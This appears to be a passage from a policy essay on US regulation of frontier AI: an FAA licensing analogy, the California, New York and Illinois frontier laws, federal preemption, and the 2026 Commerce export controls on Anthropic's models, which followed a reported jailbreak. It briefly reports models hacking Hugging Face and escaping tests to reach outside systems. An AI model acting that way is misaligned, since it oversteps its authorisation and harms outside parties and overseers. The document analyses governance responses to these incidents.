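| Aviation | Nearest equivalent in the framework |
|---|---|
| The FAA sets the certification basis | The developer writes its own safety framework |
| The FAA reviews the certification plans | The developer chooses its tests |
| The FAA or its delegates check compliance | An independent evaluator reviews the risk report |
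| Type certificate | None |
| Airworthiness certificate for each aircraft | None |
| Airworthiness directive or grounding order | Order to restrict a deployed model |

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI licensing, follows the FAA much more closely. A developer would need permission before training any model above a large compute threshold. During training, the regulator would set requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After the regulator verified the results, it would issue a card stating the conditions for legal deployment. *Certified Safe* argues that this approach suits frontier AI because there are few such models and developers build them in much the same way.

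The best reason to copy the FAA is that somebody other than the manufacturer decides when a product is ready. Boeing's managers on the 737 MAX program kept a countdown clock to remind staff of the schedule. An AI company racing its rivals is under similar pressure, and its safety staff may also struggle to stop a launch. The FAA had handed most of the checking back to Boeing, so the MAX crashes don't refute the case for independent approval, but they do show that regulators need enough staff and expertise to challenge what a company tells them.

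*Certified Safe* supports its case with the record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than 10 million flights a year. This figure makes the FAA's record look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The period also ends before a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Flying is still remarkably safe, in large part because of decades of learning from accidents.

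The Lion Air case is a strong argument for reporting near misses as well as disasters. A full account of the first flight could have given the next crew the information they needed. The framework's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would have been too long to help, because the second flight left the following day.

Grounding orders are also worth copying, preferably in more than one country. The FAA was slow to ground the 737 MAX, and other governments grounded it first. If an American regulator hesitated to block a dangerous AI model, for political or other reasons, foreign regulators could still restrict it in their own markets.

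### Where the comparison fails

The safety target is the hardest part of the FAA model to copy. *Bounding the Black Box* argues that AI regulation has no equivalent of the FAA's measurable threshold, and even the unit would be hard to choose. If people had a billion conversations a day with a model, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per conversation would mean one catastrophe a day on average. A sensible target would have to cover all of a model's use over a year, and no test can yet measure that.

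Engineers cannot calculate an AI model's risk from its parts either, because a neural network does not divide neatly into components with known failure rates. Adding a second copy of the model does not provide the backup that a second sensor provides on an aircraft, because both copies have the same weights and are likely to make the same mistakes.

Attackers are another problem with using the FAA as a model. The agency's probabilities describe accidents, and aviation handles deliberate attacks mostly through separate security measures. People seeking to use an AI model for biological weapons or cyberattacks would search for failures on purpose. If the model's safeguards fail on one request in a million, an attacker needs to find only that request and can then share it with others.

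Without accepted measures, an AI regulator would struggle to write a certification basis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar criticism of a plan that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's framework, noting that most of what the plan needed to work, including measurement methods and institutions to carry out assessments, did not yet exist. The same is true of Anthropic's framework. Despite decades of experience, the FAA misunderstood one new piece of software in a familiar aircraft, whereas every frontier model would be new software to an AI regulator and only partly understood by its developer.

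Grounding works in aviation because each aircraft needs its own certificate and is hard to hide, whereas nobody has a register of the copies of a downloaded model. A prototype aircraft also needs permission for its test flights, but a developer can freely use an unapproved model internally. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use as one of the main obstacles to its own scheme.

A regulator could not certify AI models at aviation's pace, because a model would be obsolete long before a five-year certification ended. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of almost 7,800 in five years.

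David Sacks made delay central to his attack on Amodei in August, warning that models would wait in long queues for approval while China developed AI without the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Kahn replied that plenty of regulated industries remain competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would abolish food safety rules to get more. Aviation supports his point less well, since two companies make most of the world's large airliners, though this is probably due more to the cost of developing an airliner than to regulation.

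Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But labelling a video does not hold up the release of a model, so this only partly answers Sacks. The harm from a queue depends on how long models wait, which Congress could limit. The 1938 drug law, for instance, gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a quarter in 60 days and by nearly 60% in 180. A 60-day review therefore looks tolerable for the few models that might help someone start a pandemic, while 180 days would be a serious handicap. Congress would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If the model could then go on sale by default, an understaffed regulator would end up approving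 models it had never properly examined.

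## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not created a regulator for frontier AI, but three states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws lets an official block a dangerous model.

The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". They apply to frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The states count all revenue, while Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. Under the state laws, a carmaker with revenue above the threshold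 would therefore become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training such a model.

Of the three imaginary companies, only Alder, the established lab, passes the states' higher compute threshold. If Birch, the newcomer without revenue, trained a bigger model, it would still avoid most of the duties until it had customers. The laws differ mainly in these respects:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
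|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
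| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### California's SB 53

The text of SB 53 in AGORA requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to deploy a model, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

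A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

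The 15-day deadline for incident reports does not apply when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer then has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule.

According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they know most about the technology, and public bodies then check their claims. But legislators removed some of the checking before passing the bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The amendments also removed a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's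 technology department will recommend changes to the legislature each year.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. Alder, with $6 billion in AI revenue, takes in the maximum penalty of $1 million in about an hour and a half. A developer could commit several violations at once, but even ten maximum penalties would total less than a day of Alder's revenue.

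Outsiders have little information for judging how well California enforces the law. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. The most prominent incident since the law took effect was the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hack, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. The law probably did not apply because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, even more so than Anthropic's framework does.

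### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as sent to the governor, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A judge could therefore have stopped a release before anyone was hurt, without waiting for an independent evaluator to find a danger.

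The bill also covered distillation, which Anthropic's framework leaves open. A model distilled from a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State (2025) reported that she had proposed a complete rewrite and that legislative leaders won back some of what it removed. Hochul signed the final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026. It replaced the original text with one modelled on SB 53, without the ban on unreasonably risky releases or the provision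 for injunctions.

The bill that New York's legislature passed has no audit requirement, although earlier drafts had one, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) incorrectly says that New York passed the requirement and then removed it during the negotiations with Hochul.

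The rewrite strengthened the law in a few ways. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The original limited a developer's responsibility for harm that someone else caused with its model, for example by requiring that the harm be a foreseeable "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The final version drops this condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, can write rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

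New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety, and the law gives the office no grounds to reject a developer that files correctly and pays, so the requirement does not work as a licence. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid fees.

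### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's registration system and 72-hour deadline. It also makes Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers.

Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its own safety framework. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But it can choose its auditor, require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking.

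The audit checks compliance, not whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a company called Alder has a dangerous model, Heron, and its safety framework promises only to give each model a multiple-choice biology test. If Alder gives Heron the test and publishes the result, the auditor can truthfully report that Alder kept its promise. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would also have to assess how dangerous Heron is.

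Late amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who could perform an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators also gave developers an extra year to prepare.

### What a court could already order

The enforcement sections of all three laws provide for fines and do not mention orders against a model. But each law preserves the remedies available under other laws, including injunctions.

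California's unfair competition law allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop an unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice, even one a company has only proposed. If Alder planned to release Heron without a transparency report, the state could argue that the release would be unlawful and ask a judge to delay it. New York's attorney general can seek an order against repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business, and Illinois's consumer fraud law also allows injunctions. Alder would reply that legislators made fines the only remedy for breaking the frontier laws, and a court would have to decide whether it was right.

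The state would have a harder case if Alder had published every document and Heron was dangerous anyway. It would probably have to rely on public nuisance law, which bars conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health or safety. In 2017 a California appeals court used this law to hold three companies responsible for cleaning up lead paint in older homes. That paint was already on the walls, and courts are more reluctant to stop a harm that has not happened. The state would need convincing evidence that Heron was likely to cause harm.

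Officials can also put pressure on a company before they sue. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent Elon Musk's company xAI a cease-and-desist letter because its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. That month xAI said it had added measures to reject such requests. Regulators in other countries were also investigating the company. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, does not cover this kind of harm, so the case is an example of officials using ordinary state law rather than enforcing SB 53.

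A nuisance suit over Heron would be much like the weaker version of the blocking power Anthropic proposes, in which the Agency has to go to court. Unlike the state, the Agency would not have to prove a nuisance, because an evaluator's finding of significant risk would itself be a violation. It would also start with an evaluator's report, whereas no state law entitles officials to test a model.

Most leading American developers are based in California, so a court there could easily exercise jurisdiction over them. But a California order that took a model away from customers in Texas would invite a constitutional challenge, in addition to the free speech objections that any blocking order would face.

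### What Anthropic copied and what it added

Much of Anthropic's framework comes from SB 53, including the threshold for catastrophic risk and most of the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 also has close equivalents of the published safety framework, the redaction rules, the ban on misleading statements and the 15-day deadline for incident reports.

Under the state laws, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic would require a report of any such theft. This is more sensible, because a report is most useful before anyone has used the stolen model. The table applies the rules to three invented incidents. It includes New York's original bill because that bill had the broadest definition of an incident.

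| Incident | California | New York and Illinois | New York's original bill | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies Alder's weights, and nobody has been hurt | No report | No report | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Alder loses control of a model, which injures one person | 15 days | 72 hours | Probably 72 hours | 15 days |
| A model breaks into another company's systems on its own and does $5 million of damage, without deceiving Alder | No report | No report | Probably 72 hours | No report |

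New York's original bill would have required a report when a model acted without a user's request and this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That requirement would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's framework, published before the attack became public, kept California's narrower wording.

The framework goes well beyond the state laws in other ways. It names automated research as a separate catastrophic risk, which no state does, though all three require developers to address the dangers of using their models internally. The states require risk assessments when a model is released, and Anthropic would add a public report on all of a company's models every six months. It would also require an outside evaluator to judge the risks. No state required even a compliance audit when Anthropic proposed this. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois bill that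 requires one, 26 days later. The framework also adds regular penetration tests and fines that scale with global revenue.

The proposal's biggest addition is the power to block dangerous models. New York's legislature had already voted for a similar but simpler power. The attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a release was unreasonably risky, but could have used any evidence, including the government's own tests.

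In other respects the framework is weaker than the state laws. New York and Illinois have a shorter deadline for incident reports, and all three states have a 24-hour rule for emergencies. The state laws also cover more kinds of weapons. These gaps would matter most if a federal law based on the framework replaced the state laws.

### When federal law should replace state law

Anthropic does not want Congress to preempt state law unless it also enacts a rigorous federal system that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

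Under Anthropic's recommendation, even a strong federal law would displace state rules only for the functions that Congress expressly took over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts sometimes find that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states have no room to act, even if the statute does not say so. Under the recommendation, courts could not read the federal law that way, and they would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. State rules about chatbots for children or AI in hiring would therefore survive.

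People could also still bring claims under state law. Suppose someone used Heron to make a pathogen, and the victims' families sued Alder for negligence. Alder could cite its compliance with federal rules as evidence that it had been careful. But compliance would not give it immunity, so it could not get the case dismissed by arguing that the Agency had allowed Heron to stay on sale.

This is much tougher on developers than some state proposals. A rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The families in the Heron case would probably have lost under that bill.

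One weakness of Anthropic's condition for preemption is that it compares a federal law with the framework rather than with the state laws. A federal law with a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents could satisfy Anthropic. If that law also displaced the state reporting rules, developers would no longer have to report incidents to New York or Illinois within 72 hours. Legislators could prevent this by requiring federal law to be at least as strict as every state rule it replaces. Anthropic also offers several versions of the blocking power without specifying whether a federal law would need the strongest one to displace state rules.

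In August, ARI adopted much of Anthropic's wording on preemption but set different conditions. Before Congress displaced any state law on frontier AI, ARI would require government-set safety standards, evaluation of models before release and a clear procedure for stopping dangerous ones. ARI's test is better in one respect, because Anthropic's framework lets developers write their own safety frameworks without any minimum standard.

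Illinois reduces duplication between state and federal rules without preemption. Its emergency management agency must identify federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows those federal rules counts as complying with the Illinois law. California and New York have a similar option, but only for incident reports. The state law remains in place in case Congress or a federal agency later weakens the federal rules.

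### The case for one national rule

AI companies sell the same model in every state, so each new state law can affect the whole country. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. If 20 states set different deadlines, audits and definitions, safety staff could spend much of their time reporting the same facts in different ways.

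So far, the three frontier laws are poor evidence for this complaint, because their definitions and thresholds are nearly identical. A developer that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have met the strictest reporting and audit requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the states have created "what is essentially a national framework" without Congress. State laws could still diverge, since New York's new office can add requirements and other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, are considering bills.

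The power to block models is a much stronger reason for a national rule. If Illinois alone banned Heron, an attacker could use it from Indiana and release a pathogen that spread to Chicago. If a state could block Heron everywhere, its officials would be deciding for people who cannot vote for them. The federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to judge some of the dangers. Congress could create a national blocking power without preempting every state law on AI or protecting developers from lawsuits.

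There are also good reasons to keep the states involved. The Standard reported that Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because it has been deadlocked on data protection and AI. If Congress had that authority, passed a weak law and failed to update it, states could not fill the gap. CSIS adds that state experiments give Congress useful information. The most burdensome proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss the heads of a federal AI regulator, but he cannot dismiss a state attorney general.

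Congress could also choose the wrong national rule. Copying SB 53 would be the easiest option, because the largest developers already have to comply with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 gives officials no way to set and enforce safety standards and lacks a good way to keep up with the technology. The group preferred New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases, which Hochul and the legislature removed a few months later. A national version of SB 53 that preempted stronger laws would stop states from trying that ban again.

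### The Trump administration's campaign against state laws

The administration has tried several ways to override or discourage state AI laws. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House then told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state rules interfered with the commission's work.

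In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". The money at risk included broadband grants, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway later that month. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

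An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Unusually, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the federal government could override parts of the law for its own suppliers.

States have kept legislating despite the campaign. Illinois passed its law several months after the order, and Governor Gavin Newsom considered another round of AI bills in September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance". Congress has not passed the preemption law that Trump wants. Unless it does or a court intervenes before 1 January, the largest developers will have to register in New York and Illinois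 and report serious incidents there within 72 hours.

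## What the executive branch did without a new law

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, eight days before Amodei's essay appeared. It invited developers to let the government test their models and disclaimed any power to license them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### The June executive order

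The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement that would let a developer:

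- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The lobbying firm BGR Group notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14 days.

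The Treasury, the NSA and the national cybersecurity agency lead this work. The executive order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. The deadline for the voluntary arrangement was 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The White House was still keeping the arrangement's rules secret in September.

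The order gives nobody the power to block a model's release. A developer can decline to take part, or release its model after the 30 days whatever the testers find. Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause does not forbid officials from imposing such a requirement under another law, and a separate clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for testing.

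### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

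The letter did not explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, who defended the government, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He also said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government used export controls as a last resort.

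Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company also said that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to every developer would halt all new releases. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government.

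More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he cited CAISI as the body responsible for such assessments. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case, because it described the technique and named a rival model that could do the same. But the company ran that comparison itself, and CAISI may have seen something it could not disclose.

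On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's lawyers. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick's letter sets no criteria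 for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

The episode gives some support to the case for a regulator that can issue orders itself. As in the first Heron example, a direct order led to stronger filters within weeks, whereas a lawsuit might have taken a year. The episode also shows the downside of acting on weak evidence. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to withdraw. If the company is right about GPT-5.5, an attacker could have switched to that model the same evening.

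### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and need not be public. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

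Neither provision fits the case well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians. It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as receiving an export, since the model stays on the company's servers. Commerce had advised businesses in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

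Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access amounts to handing over the technology because it enables distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the regulations treat ordinary software more leniently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

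Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for building an attack tool might qualify. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

A court might well have ruled against Commerce, but Anthropic did not sue. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. Such lawsuits are difficult anyway because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore had to argue that Commerce had exceeded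 its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

Export law is also a poor safety tool, even where it applies. It restricts foreigners, and it blocked everyone's access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans, including criminals. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so they would be weakest against open-weight models.

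### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that agreeing was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible.

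OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June and described it as temporary, Reuters reported in *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*. The administration would approve customers case by case, but the eligibility criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk below critical. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one.

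The White House cleared GPT-5.6 for general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, according to DW (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, and Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of restriction | Order from the Commerce Secretary, after release | Request from two White House offices, before release |
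| Legal authority | Export Control Reform Act and a regulation on military intelligence | None needed for a request |
| Reason | A jailbreak that exposed cyber abilities | General concern about cybersecurity |
| Duration | 12 to 30 June, partly eased on 26 June | 26 June to 9 July |
| How it ended | New filter and three commitments | Tests, talks and changes to the model |
| Appeal | None offered, though a customer sued | No order to appeal against |

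OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, an unnamed source said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. Kessler made the threat almost explicit in July, when asked about developers who do not follow the voluntary route in the June order. He said they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

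### Fears of selective treatment

Anthropic already had reason to suspect the administration's motives. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. The judge who reviewed the government's justification called the record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

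Hegseth then welcomed the export controls as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable, it is hard to see why the government restricted only Fable.

The request to OpenAI is the best evidence that officials were not retaliating against Anthropic, because it shows they were also worried about a rival's model. They may have treated OpenAI more gently because it agreed to wait, while Anthropic, according to Sacks, had refused to act. Anthropic's model was also already on sale, which made the matter more urgent.

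On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions whose answers would help settle the matter. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and whether it had evaluated every developer's models against the same standard. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) suggested that the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was and what steps would remove it. Without a published standard, a company that the government had blacklisted three months earlier was bound to see even a fair decision as favouritism.

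### The White House Accord

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which models had escaped from a test and reached outside systems. The administration responded with another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. That day, he also ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI.

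The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
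3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text leaves open turning these measures into law later, but it creates no legal duty now. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

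In some ways the accord requires more than Anthropic's framework, which does not cover chemical weapons or require a board committee. But if an outside auditor found that Heron's safeguards did not work, the board of Alder, the company selling it, would decide whether to keep it on the market. If the board kept selling Heron, the government could not use the accord to stop it.

Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

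### What a statute would change

By the time of the accord, the government had already blocked one company's models and delayed another's. Opponents of a blocking power could no longer assume that inaction by Congress would stop the government from blocking models. Supporters had learned that the government could act within hours, but only on doubtful legal authority or with the developer's consent.

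At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for all of them. When a Republican asked a similar question, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

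Anthropic wanted a statute for both reasons. Even on the day it lost its models, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The draft bill it later gave Congress can be read as a reaction to this experience.

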